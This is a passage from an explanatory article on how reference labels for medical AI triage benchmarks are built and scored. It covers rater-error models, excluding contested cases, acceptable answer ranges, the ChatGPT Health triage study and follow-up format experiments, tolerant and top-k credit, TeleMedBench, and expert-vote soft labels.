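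P(class k | labels) = π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … / the same product summed over all classes

Suppose 20% of patients are urgent and the rest are routine. Rater A correctly labels 95% of urgent patients (a sensitivity of 0.95) and 98% of routine patients (a specificity of 0.98). Raters B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. A labels one patient urgent, but B and C label the same patient routine.

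| | If the patient is urgent | If the patient is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A says urgent | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B says routine | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C says routine | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.0304 | 0.0102 |

The probability that the patient is urgent is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0102), or about 75%. A majority vote would have labeled the patient routine. The model's result matches A's opinion because A rarely raises a false alarm, while B and C each miss 40% of urgent patients.

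The result is sensitive to A's error rates. If A's specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.98, the probability would fall to 37% and the label would change to routine. A would then raise ten false alarms per hundred routine patients instead of two, a difference that is hard to measure if the raters have labelled only a few dozen cases together.

In practice, nobody knows the error tables in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates:

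1. Start with the votes. A patient whom two of three raters called urgent begins with a 67% probability of being urgent.
2. Estimate the class prior and the error tables from these probabilities (the M-step). The new prior is the average probability across all patients. If the probabilities of being urgent add up to 20 across all patients, and to 12 across those whom B called urgent, B's estimated sensitivity is 12/20 = 0.6.
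3. Put the new prior and tables into the formula to update each patient's probabilities (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Estimating each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with the prior, takes at least three raters, as *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out. Two raters who answer a yes-or-no question can produce four patterns of answers. Because the shares of the four patterns must add up to 100%, only three are independent, which is too few to estimate two sensitivities, two specificities and a prior. Three raters give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

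Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. Four of the dentists recognised 90–99% of healthy teeth but only 41–71% of decayed ones. The fifth recognised 91% of decayed teeth but only 69% of healthy ones. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. The model gives this dentist's findings of decay less weight than those of the other four, who seldom report decay in healthy teeth.

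### One anaesthetist's patient, four answers

The model can be far too confident when there is little data. In Dawid and Skene's data on 45 patients, the five anaesthetists disagreed about patient 36. Two chose category 3, two chose category 4, and the fifth, who rated every patient three times, chose category 3 twice and category 4 once.

| Analysis | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene's original fit | 0% | 100% |
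| Pullin and colleagues, single best estimate | 100% | 0% |
| Pullin and colleagues, averaged over plausible estimates | 78% | 22% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 73% | 27% |

In *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) called the original result suspicious. Category 4 was the rarest, and the anaesthetists were unanimous about it for only one patient, so the data provide very little evidence of how well each of them recognised it. Zhao and colleagues also showed that the EM algorithm's result depends on its starting point. If it begins with every category equally likely for every patient, those probabilities never change.

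They attributed the false certainty to the model having too many parameters, and removed some. But Pullin and colleagues kept the full model and got almost the same probabilities as the smaller one by averaging over many plausible error tables instead of using only the best-fitting one. The false certainty therefore seems to come mostly from treating rough estimates of the error rates as exact. Anyone who builds an answer key this way should average the same way, and should be suspicious of a 100% certain label from a split panel.

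Simple voting may be the better choice when there are many good raters. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* cites earlier studies in which voting outperformed the Dawid-Skene model with 10–20 fairly accurate raters, because the more complex model fitted noise.

### When the raters share errors or values

The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true class is known. Suppose B and C both call a patient urgent. With the error rates and prior above, the formula gives a 69% probability that they are right. But if C trained under B and always copies B's answer, the formula counts one opinion twice. The correct probability is then 43%, low enough to change the label.

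Raters can make the same mistakes without knowing each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe the disease is. Doctors, too, tend to miss the same mild cases. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) add a difficulty level for each case, so their model predicts more mistakes on hard ones. A simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. This is a fair argument against using one senior doctor's opinion as the truth, but the simulation doesn't show that the model works better than a vote.

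The assumption that every case has one true class causes a different problem. It is reasonable for tooth decay, which a dentist could confirm by opening the tooth, but much less so for the urgency of a patient with a 15% chance of a heart attack. Suppose ten doctors agree on that risk, but seven would see such patients within a week and three would see them today because they consider a missed heart attack far worse than a wasted appointment. The model will probably estimate a low specificity for the three, and will then give less weight to their "urgent" labels on every other patient, including those with clear danger signs.

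In this respect, the model can disadvantage a minority more than a vote does. A vote overrules the three doctors one case at a time and still counts them equally on the next. More data wouldn't help, because the more often they apply their threshold, the more confidently the model classes their answers as mistakes. The error tables are still useful for describing who disagrees and in which direction, but someone has to ask the doctors whether the cause is skill or values, because the tables don't show it.

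### Eleven intensive-care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested how different ways of choosing labels affect a model trained on them. Eleven intensive-care consultants from a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 patient records from A, relatively stable, to E, severely unstable. Each record gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, the oxygen supplied, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

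The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died in that time. An A counted as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death. The models' ratings had an average pairwise kappa of only 0.255, so a hospital's software would have behaved quite differently depending on which consultant had labelled its training data.

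A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 in Bern. Sylolypavan and colleagues then measured how "learnable" each consultant's ratings were by training a model on some of them and testing how well it predicted the rest. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 had an F1 of 0.438 in Bern. They recommend checking learnability before forming a consensus.

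That advice needs better evidence. The study's version of F1 equals accuracy when each record has one label, so tossing a coin between discharge and death would have scored about 0.5, higher than either consensus model. The models scored badly largely because every prediction of B, C or D counted as wrong. The models for two of the most learnable consultants also correctly predicted the most discharges, so the selected group may have done better because it gave more As rather than because its judgments were more consistent.

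A second experiment supports this suspicion. It used five hours of readings for each patient and, in one version, counted middling average ratings as predictions of discharge. The selected consultants then had only a slight advantage. Across individual consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was −0.51, so the more learnable consultants tended to do worse.

Ratings are easier to learn when they follow a simple rule, as well as when they are consistent. If a consultant rated every patient C, the ratings would be perfectly predictable but useless. Two consultants can also each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Consultants 2 and 8 both had highly learnable ratings, but their models had a kappa of only 0.27 in Bern. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may be valid and clinically useful. Showing raters some of the same records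 twice would be a simpler way to find those who contradict themselves, and the team planned to do this next.

### Throwing out the contested cases

Some developers avoid combining opinions by keeping only the cases on which the experts agree. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, did this for outpatient referral in China, where patients often go straight to a hospital and need to know which department to visit. Two physicians independently chose a department for each case. Of 1,000 dialogues between patients and an AI system, 612 remained in the benchmark. Of 2,000 medical records, 860 remained, all with identical labels from both physicians.

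The physicians also checked for problems such as incomplete histories and breaches of privacy, so not all of the missing cases were contested. But for the records, Liu and colleagues say they resolved disagreements "by exclusion rather than arbitration" to make the labels more reliable. Excluding contested cases probably does make the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier.

A benchmark can become easier if it keeps only the cases on which two experts agree. In the earlier example of 100 yes/no cases, 95% of experts agree on each of 70 cases and 60% agree on each of the other 30. Two randomly chosen experts would give the same answer on about 63 of the 70 clear cases and 16 of the 30 divisive ones. Keeping only those cases would reduce the share of divisive cases from 30% to about 20%.

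| | All 100 cases, labelled by one expert | The 79 cases on which two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Another individual expert | 79% | 87% |
| Model that always gives the majority answer | 84.5% | 94% |

Removing cases on which two experts disagree raises every score without anyone becoming better at medicine. Some divisive cases also remain because both experts happened to agree, and in about 31% of those, both gave the minority answer. Agreement between two people is therefore weak evidence that a case has only one defensible answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, other doctors chose the agreed department in only 87% of a sample of 31 dialogues.

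The filter matters even more for claims about real use, because a hospital can't turn away patients whom two physicians would send to different departments. After asking five questions, GPT-5 chose the agreed department for 73% of the 860 records, using the larger hospital's list of 45 departments. That is about 630 of the 2,000 records that the physicians originally received. Its accuracy on the other 1,140 is unknown. Those records may well include many patients with symptoms in two parts of the body or a condition that two departments treat, and these patients are the most likely to need help choosing.

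Discarding cases is reasonable when the question is flawed, for example because it refers to a missing scan. It can also be reasonable in a test of basic competence, which aims to catch mistakes that no doctor would make. But developers should report how many cases they removed and why, and keep the contested ones as a separate set. Without that set, nobody can tell whether a model is less confident when choosing a department for a difficult referral than for an easy one.

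### Waiting to see what happens

Later evidence can replace some opinions altogether. In the study by Krause and colleagues, specialists looked for swelling at the centre of the retina by searching flat photographs for fatty deposits, which are only an indirect sign of it. An OCT scan, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section, can reveal the swelling itself, so it could settle a dispute that more discussion might not. Krause and colleagues recommend including such scans in future answer keys.

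A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but the result still depends on a pathologist's opinion of the slide. Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists agree well on invasive cancer but poorly on atypia. Doctors also order biopsies mainly for lumps that worry them, so if a model flags a lump that the doctor dismissed, there is no biopsy to show which was right. An answer key that contains only biopsied lumps therefore leaves out the cases in which the model might have caught a cancer the doctor missed. Following up the patients who had no biopsy can reveal some of those cancers, but it may take years.

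Follow-up also works better for testing probabilities than for judging single decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients with chest pain a 10% risk of a heart attack within a month. If about 20 have one, the estimates were good on average, whatever a panel of cardiologists would have said. But sending home a patient with a 1% risk may have been the right decision even if that patient then has a heart attack.

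The patient is the best source for some questions. Two doctors may disagree about how much a worn knee should hurt, but the patient can report how much it hurts, and report it again six months after an operation. Pain scores can therefore show whether patients felt better, but not whether the relief was worth the risk of surgery, which is for each patient to judge.

Some apparent outcomes are opinions. In the Bern records, a patient's death was a fact, but discharge was a doctor's decision that could depend on whether another ward had a free bed. Outcomes also don't always measure what the raters were asked to judge. The consultants were rating how ill a patient was, and many patients who arrive in intensive care extremely ill later recover.

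Treatment also changes outcomes. A patient with a severe infection may survive because a doctor recognised the danger and gave antibiotics within the hour. If the answer key labelled survivors "not urgent", the doctor's judgement would count as an error even though acting on it saved the patient.

The hardest limit is that each patient gets only one course of treatment. If the 63-year-old man with lung cancer has surgery and lives for four years, nobody will know how long he would have lived with chemotherapy and radiation. Comparing him with patients who had the other treatment doesn't solve the problem, because they may have been sicker before treatment, as in the Watson survival comparison.

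A randomised trial removes that bias by assigning treatments by chance, but it measures the effect on a group. Suppose 60 of 100 patients survive with treatment A and 50 of 100 with treatment B. A might save ten people in every hundred who would have died with B, and harm nobody. The totals would be the same if A saved 50 people who would have died with B and killed 40 who would have survived with it. The trial gives doctors a good reason to prefer A when they know nothing more about a patient, but it can't show which treatment would have been better for any one person in the trial.

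## Accepting more than one answer

Some cases still have two defensible answers after the experts have discussed them and the outcome is known. The people writing the answer key can then accept both by defining an acceptable range, which is a set of answers that each earn full credit. On an ordered scale such as urgency, the range is usually two neighbouring levels. For unordered choices such as drugs or hospital departments, it is a list.

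The choice of which cases get a range of accepted answers, and how wide to make it, can change a study's main result. A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, is an example. The researchers published their labels, prompts and correspondence with peer reviewers, and another team then ran the same cases on other models.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from January 9 to 11 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. For each of these 60 vignettes, the chatbot had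 to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: monitor at home
- B: make a doctor's appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor in 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to the emergency department

One author collected guidelines for every scenario. Three physicians, including that author, then classified each vignette separately and resolved disagreements by consensus. They assigned a single level when the evidence supported only one, and two adjacent levels when both were clinically reasonable. For example, they assigned only level D to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but accepted either C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg.

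The three physicians' Fleiss' kappa was 0.90, far above the 0.383 of the Glasgow intensive-care consultants. This must be partly because all three used the same guidelines and belonged to the same research team. The figure is good evidence that they applied those guidelines consistently, but doctors elsewhere might disagree with them about which cases have one acceptable level and which have two.

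Half of the vignettes ended up with one correct level and half with two. The team called the first group clear cases and the second edge cases. Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined the patient's race and gender with two optional additions: a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 replies, each from a new conversation.

| Accepted level | Vignettes | Correct | Too low | Too high |
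|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| A or B | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B or C | 4 | 75.0% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| C or D | 24 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

ChatGPT Health was right in 66.2% of replies to clear cases and about 96% of replies to edge cases. News coverage used the 51.6% figure instead. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reported that the system had under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

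### Four vignettes of two conditions

That percentage comes from 64 replies to four vignettes, which describe only two patients.

| Emergency vignette | Replies that chose C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have helped only partly. Blood oxygen is slightly low, carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and peak flow is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. Ramaswamy and colleagues read this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within two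 days.

If the three physicians had accepted either C or D for asthma, all 28 of those replies would have been correct. Under-triage of emergencies would then have been 5 of 32, or 16%, with no change in ChatGPT Health's replies. The strict label seems right for the version with measurements, since rising carbon dioxide can mean that an asthma patient is tiring. It is harder to defend for the symptoms-only version, which kept the label D after the team had removed the numbers that best supported it. The acceptable answers depend on what the person answering knows, so two versions with different information may need different ranges.

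Other labels in the same key look generous. For acute appendicitis, black stools from a bleeding stomach, and a hot swollen joint that might be infected, the key accepts C as well as D. A chatbot that told these patients to see a doctor within two days would score as well as one that sent them to hospital. Many emergency physicians would probably call the two-day advice under-triage for appendicitis. Readers also can't tell from the 99.5% figure for vignettes labelled C or D how often ChatGPT Health chose each level.

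### What guessing earns

Accepting a range of answers makes a case easier to get right by luck. A random guess among four letters is right 25% of the time when one letter is accepted and 50% when two are. Always answering C does much better on this test, because the ranges cluster at the urgent end. C is correct for 38 of the 60 vignettes, or 63% (10 labelled C, 4 labelled B or C, and 24 labelled C or D).

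| Strategy | Clear cases | Edge cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Always C | 33% | 93% | 63% |
| ChatGPT Health | 66% | 96% | 81% |

The 96% is much less impressive than it looks. ChatGPT Health did better on edge cases than always answering C would, but only because of the two vignettes labelled A or B, where C is wrong. On the other 28 edge vignettes, always answering C would score 100%, and ChatGPT Health scored 96%. Its 66% on clear cases is better evidence of skill, since always answering C would score half that.

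The published definition of an acceptable reply does not quite match the rule used to calculate the 96%. It accepts any reply at or above the "acceptable clinical floor", the lowest level considered safe. By that definition, sending every patient to the emergency department would be acceptable, and 477 of the 480 edge-case replies (99.4%) would have passed. The 96% was calculated by also counting replies above the range as errors, which is more sensible.

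### What the reviewers said

Ramaswamy and colleagues' peer-review file contains most of the objections that critics later raised in public. One reviewer asked whether the even split between clear and edge cases "just happened". The team replied that the split was a coincidence that resulted from the physicians' classifications. The same reviewer worried that a major claim rested on only four emergency vignettes. The team conceded that the sample was small but called the failures unambiguous. It also tested four more emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right.

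Adding these replies to the original 64 would reduce under-triage from 33 of 64 (51.6%) to 33 of 192 (17%). Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot would miss a real emergency, because each depends on how many easy and hard emergencies the team chose to write. The contrast between them is more useful. Co-author Girish Nadkarni said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right". The trouble came in cases where a patient was getting worse over time. That reading is plausible, but it rests on only two patients. The additional test also took place on January 27, when OpenAI may have been running a different version of the model.

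In the second round, the reviewer noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that asthma dominated the errors. The reviewer also argued that the 16 variants had hardly affected the answers, so the team had not really tested the model 960 times. The reviewer is right about precision, because 16 near-copies of one asthma patient mostly show how the chatbot handles that patient and reveal very little about other emergencies.

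The other main objection concerned the prompt, which required a single letter, an explanation of at most 150 words and a confidence score. It also told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. The reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its replies into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the forced choice because it left less room for subjective interpretation of the replies, but listed it as a limitation. They had not tested any other wording.

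OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a similar complaint, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In Medical Economics, the company said the product was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still available to only a limited number of users. Digital Health Insights reports that the Mount Sinai researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that their vignettes were standardised and clearly written. In the peer-review file, they argue that a tool that fails with clear information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts real people give.

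That argument is reasonable about the information patients provide, but it doesn't account for follow-up questions. A real patient may leave out the four inhaler doses, which makes triage harder, but can also say whether the inhaler is still helping if asked. The test allowed neither omissions nor follow-up questions, so its error rate could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

### The same cases in four formats

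Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the prompt mattered. Their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports two studies that at first seem to contradict each other.

The first used 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models answered them: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were right 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions like those in the original test, and 70.1% of the time when the messages were written as a patient might write them and the models could answer freely.

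One asthma scenario produced a much larger effect. Each model answered it 25 times by letter and 25 times in free text, with nothing else changed. When the models had to give a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care all 25 times. The two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

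The second study used the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, so the study tested six models. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts and the urgency of the originals, and the team replaced eight that did not. Two LLM judges assigned each free-text reply to one of the four levels.

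| Message | Form of answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models did slightly worse in free text, scoring 5.7 points lower on the patient-style message than when they answered with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the article that natural conversation restores performance, but they now say this doesn't hold in general. The scenarios differed between the studies, and some of the patient-style messages in the first left out measurements. The first study also changed both the format and the models' background instructions, so it can't show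 which change helped.

In a follow-up on smaller open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the patient-style versions to two sizes of Gemma 3 and again found effects in both directions. The smaller model scored 55% when answering with a letter and 72% in free text, while the larger scored 82% and 72%. In nearly all the cases that a model got right in one format and wrong in the other, the two answers differed by a single level. An answer key that accepted one level either side of the original label would therefore have hidden most of the effect.

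The emergency figures in the second Macquarie study have the same weakness as the original 51.6%, since they come from the same four vignettes. They are also not a retest of ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. The closest comparison is the Mount Sinai data for the basic form of those vignettes, where ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four. Even that result is fragile, because ChatGPT Health chose D for the symptoms-only asthma patient in only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the basic one.

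### Advice to be seen today

The scale explains much of the 50% in free text. Level D means going to the emergency department now, and level C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The scale has no level in between for same-day care, which was the usual advice for the emergencies that the judges marked as under-triaged. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

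The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they mapped this kind of advice to C. Every free-text reply they scored below D was same-day advice. If they had rounded "today" up to D instead of down to C, under-triage in that format would have been zero. Neither rounding is quite right, because a same-day clinic visit is safer than waiting two days but may still be too slow for someone with ketoacidosis. Adding a "today" level would have been better than widening the range, because it would have kept these answers separate from advice to wait until tomorrow.

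The two judges also disagreed about such replies. Of 12 free-text replies about the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, one judge classified 3 as D and the other classified 6 as D. Across all the vignettes, they disagreed on 11.5% of replies to the patient-style messages.

A single level doesn't suit conditional advice. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made going to hospital depend on information the model hadn't been given, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included at least one question. A doctor on the telephone would wait for the answer before deciding. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a test can score the advice the model gives after receiving them.

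Their results show that measured accuracy depends on the format, but not that the format alone caused the original failures. The models gave new replies in each format, so a model may really have given different advice when it had to choose a letter. The letters were also scored directly, whereas two judges had to assess the prose.

### One clinician against the key

To check the judges, a physician on the Macquarie team labelled 24 free-text replies without seeing the judges' labels. The team had chosen many of these replies because the judges disagreed about them. It then asked the physician what the model had literally recommended in 15 replies, and what would have been appropriate.

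The physician agreed with at least one judge on the literal recommendation in all 15 cases, but the level the physician thought appropriate fell within the key's accepted range in only 6. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the medicine, not about how to read the replies. Two of the replies responded to symptoms-only emergency vignettes, one about asthma and one about ketoacidosis. The physician classed both as C, considered C appropriate, and rated both safe.

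The 15 replies were those on which the physician had already departed from either the range or both judges, so six out of 15 doesn't estimate how often doctors would reject this key. One physician's opinion also can't overturn a consensus of three. But the result does suggest that there can be real disagreement outside a team even when kappa within it is 0.90. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also miscount the vignettes with two accepted levels, giving 24 when the original supplement lists 30, of which 24 are C or D.

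### Comparing a model with itself

Some findings compare a model's answers with one another, so they don't depend on where the range of accepted answers ends. In the edge cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the basic version 3.3% of the time without the reassuring remark from family or friends, and 13.3% of the time with it. About half of all these changes were towards less urgent care. They barely affect the accuracy score, because a patient who moves from D to C is still within a range of C or D.

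A friend's remark can change a model's answer in clear cases too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, it chose the emergency department in all 8 variants without the remark and in 1 of the 8 with it. It is debatable whether C is acceptable for this patient, but it is hard to see why a friend's lack of concern should decide that.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a vignette about suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal laboratory results do not make a suicidal patient safer, so the inconsistency counts against the product whatever level of urgency the answer key assigns.

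### Credit for being one level too cautious

Other studies keep a single label but give credit for answers close to it. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, tested models on 2,000 emergency department records. The reference labels were the hospital's recorded triage levels, on a five-level scale. A strict score counted only exact matches. A tolerant score also counted answers one level more urgent, to allow for differences between clinicians without rewarding under-triage.

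Using only symptoms and basic patient details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% on the strict measure and 82.8% on the tolerant one. A version that could also look up medical abstracts scored higher on the strict measure (64.1%) but lower on the tolerant one (78.2%), presumably because more of the first version's errors were on the cautious side.

The tolerant rule can also reward a useless strategy. Most of the patients were at level 3, and the next largest group was at level 2. A program that put every patient at level 2 would get credit for everyone in both groups without distinguishing between them. Accepting errors in only one direction makes sense when under-triage is worse than over-triage, but the evaluator still needs to report how often the model's answers got credit only because of the tolerant rule.

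### Several guesses, or several judges

Top-k credit lets the model give several answers and counts the case as correct if any of them matches the label. It differs from an acceptable range, which adds answers to the key. Gaber and colleagues asked for three diagnoses per patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.2% when they checked each diagnosis separately and 82.0% when one match was enough. For medical specialties, the figures were 78.3% and 88.1%.

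A longer list of answers is more likely to include the right one by chance. In a hospital with ten departments, three different random guesses include the right one 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a single guess. Whether a list deserves credit depends on who will use it. A doctor can order tests to distinguish between three possible diagnoses, but a patient at the hospital entrance needs to know which department to go to first. Top-k credit is even harder to justify when the question is how urgently a patient needs care, because a reply that lists both "stay at home" and "go to hospital" doesn't help the patient.

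Evaluators can also keep two clinicians' verdicts separate instead of merging them. A model's answer then counts as correct if at least one clinician agrees with it (a union rule) or only if both do (an intersection rule). Gaber and colleagues applied both rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a predicted diagnosis matched the recorded one. Two pairs of clinicians checked separate samples.

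| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician agreed with the model (union) | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Both clinicians agreed with the model (intersection) | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| The clinicians disagreed with each other | 19.8% | 30.0% |

The third row is the first minus the second. If two clinicians give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any answer from the model will match one of them. Whatever it answered, the model therefore passed these cases under the union rule and failed them under the intersection rule. They made up 20% of the first sample and 30% of the second.

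Leaving out the cases where the clinicians disagreed, and reporting them separately, is more informative. The first pair agreed on 80.2% of cases, and the model matched them on 75.4%, or 94% of the cases where they agreed. The second pair agreed on 70.0%, and the model matched them on 66.0%, again 94%. The intersection scores differed by nine points because the second pair agreed with each other less often.

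### Graded matching in TeleMedBench

A list of acceptable answers will always leave something out. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMedBench*, a November 2026 benchmark of simulated online consultations, try to solve this by letting the grader accept answers that the key doesn't contain. Language models drafted the reference plans, and at least two physicians reviewed each case. An LLM judge then compares the tested model's plan with the reference on six points, including diagnosis, medication and referral. It grades each one accurate, acceptable or unacceptable, and the first two grades both pass:

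pass rate = (accurate + acceptable) / all applicable cases

For referrals, the judge first classifies the urgency as emergency, soon or elective, then rates how well the department fits. Cardiology and cardiovascular medicine count as the same department. A department that differs from the reference can still earn credit if it suits the patient's condition and can provide the care the patient needs. A fixed table converts the urgency and the department match into a grade.

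Some errors override the table. If the reference answer is an in-person visit and the model's answer is to go only if the patient doesn't improve, the referral is unacceptable even if it names the right department. A referral is also unacceptable if it tells a patient who is already in hospital to leave and seek care elsewhere. An error of one urgency level does not override the table by itself.

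This is a sensible way to separate harmless differences from dangerous ones, but it leaves much of the decision to the judge instead of the physicians who wrote the answer key. When Zhu and colleagues scored the same consultations three times, the judge gave the same verdict on referrals in 97.6–99.2% of cases, depending on the model. That is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but it could still be too lenient each time.

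Across the models, 74–93% of referrals passed, compared with only 35–50% of medication plans. The models may be worse at prescribing, but the medication rules are also narrower. A substitute for a core drug fails unless the reference allows it or the judge can reliably confirm that it is equivalent. A sound prescription that the reviewers hadn't considered could therefore fail, and the pass rates don't show how often this happened.

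The test is still hard even though it tolerates different answers on each point, because a consultation must pass every applicable point. On the public cases, GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting passed 86% of referrals but only 30.2% of complete clinical plans. After the separate checks on communication and use of software tools, 23.4% of its consultations passed overall.

### How wide to make a range

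Accepting a wide range of answers gives full credit to some real errors, while accepting a narrow range gives no credit to some sound answers. Suppose 100 patients could each plausibly be rated C (see a doctor within two days) or D (go to the emergency department). Only D is safe for 20 of them, and either level is fine for the other 80. One model sends only those 20 to the emergency department, another tells all 100 to see a doctor within two days, and a third sends all 100 to the emergency department.

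| Key | Picks out the 20 | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D for all 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D for all 100 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| D for the 20, C or D for the rest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The wide key gives the same score to the model that finds the dangerous cases and the one that misses them all. The narrow key ranks the model that finds them far below the one that sends everybody to hospital. Setting the range case by case fixes both problems, but only if the vignettes contain enough information for physicians to identify the 20 dangerous cases. Even then, the model that always answers D gets full marks. If unnecessary emergency visits matter, the evaluator has to count them separately or set the boundary by weighing the harm of each kind of mistake.

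A second panel can test whether the ranges are right. Doctors who had no part in writing the key would each choose one level for every vignette, without seeing the accepted answers. If several of them independently choose C for the symptoms-only asthma patient, a key that accepts only D is probably too narrow. If all of them choose D for appendicitis, a key that also accepts C is probably too generous. The evaluators should do this before they see any model's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to widen a range to help a favoured model or narrow it to make a failure more striking.

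## Using the spread of expert opinion as the label

If nine doctors in ten would send a patient to hospital and the tenth would wait two days, an acceptable range that includes both options gives both answers the same credit. A soft label keeps the proportions, 90% and 10%, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score a model against them.

### Credit in proportion to votes

Medical schools have used a simple version of this for decades. *Script Concordance Tests* recommends the format for ambiguous situations that ordinary exams measure poorly. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis such as a diagnosis, and then one new fact. The candidate chooses a number from −2 to +2 to show how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, with 0 for no change. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, explains that credit depends on how many members of an expert panel gave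 the same answer. The usual formula is:

credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

For example, a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, then notices that one calf is swollen. Six of ten experts answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. A candidate gets 6/6 = 1 point for answering +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for +2, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for 0, and nothing for either negative answer.

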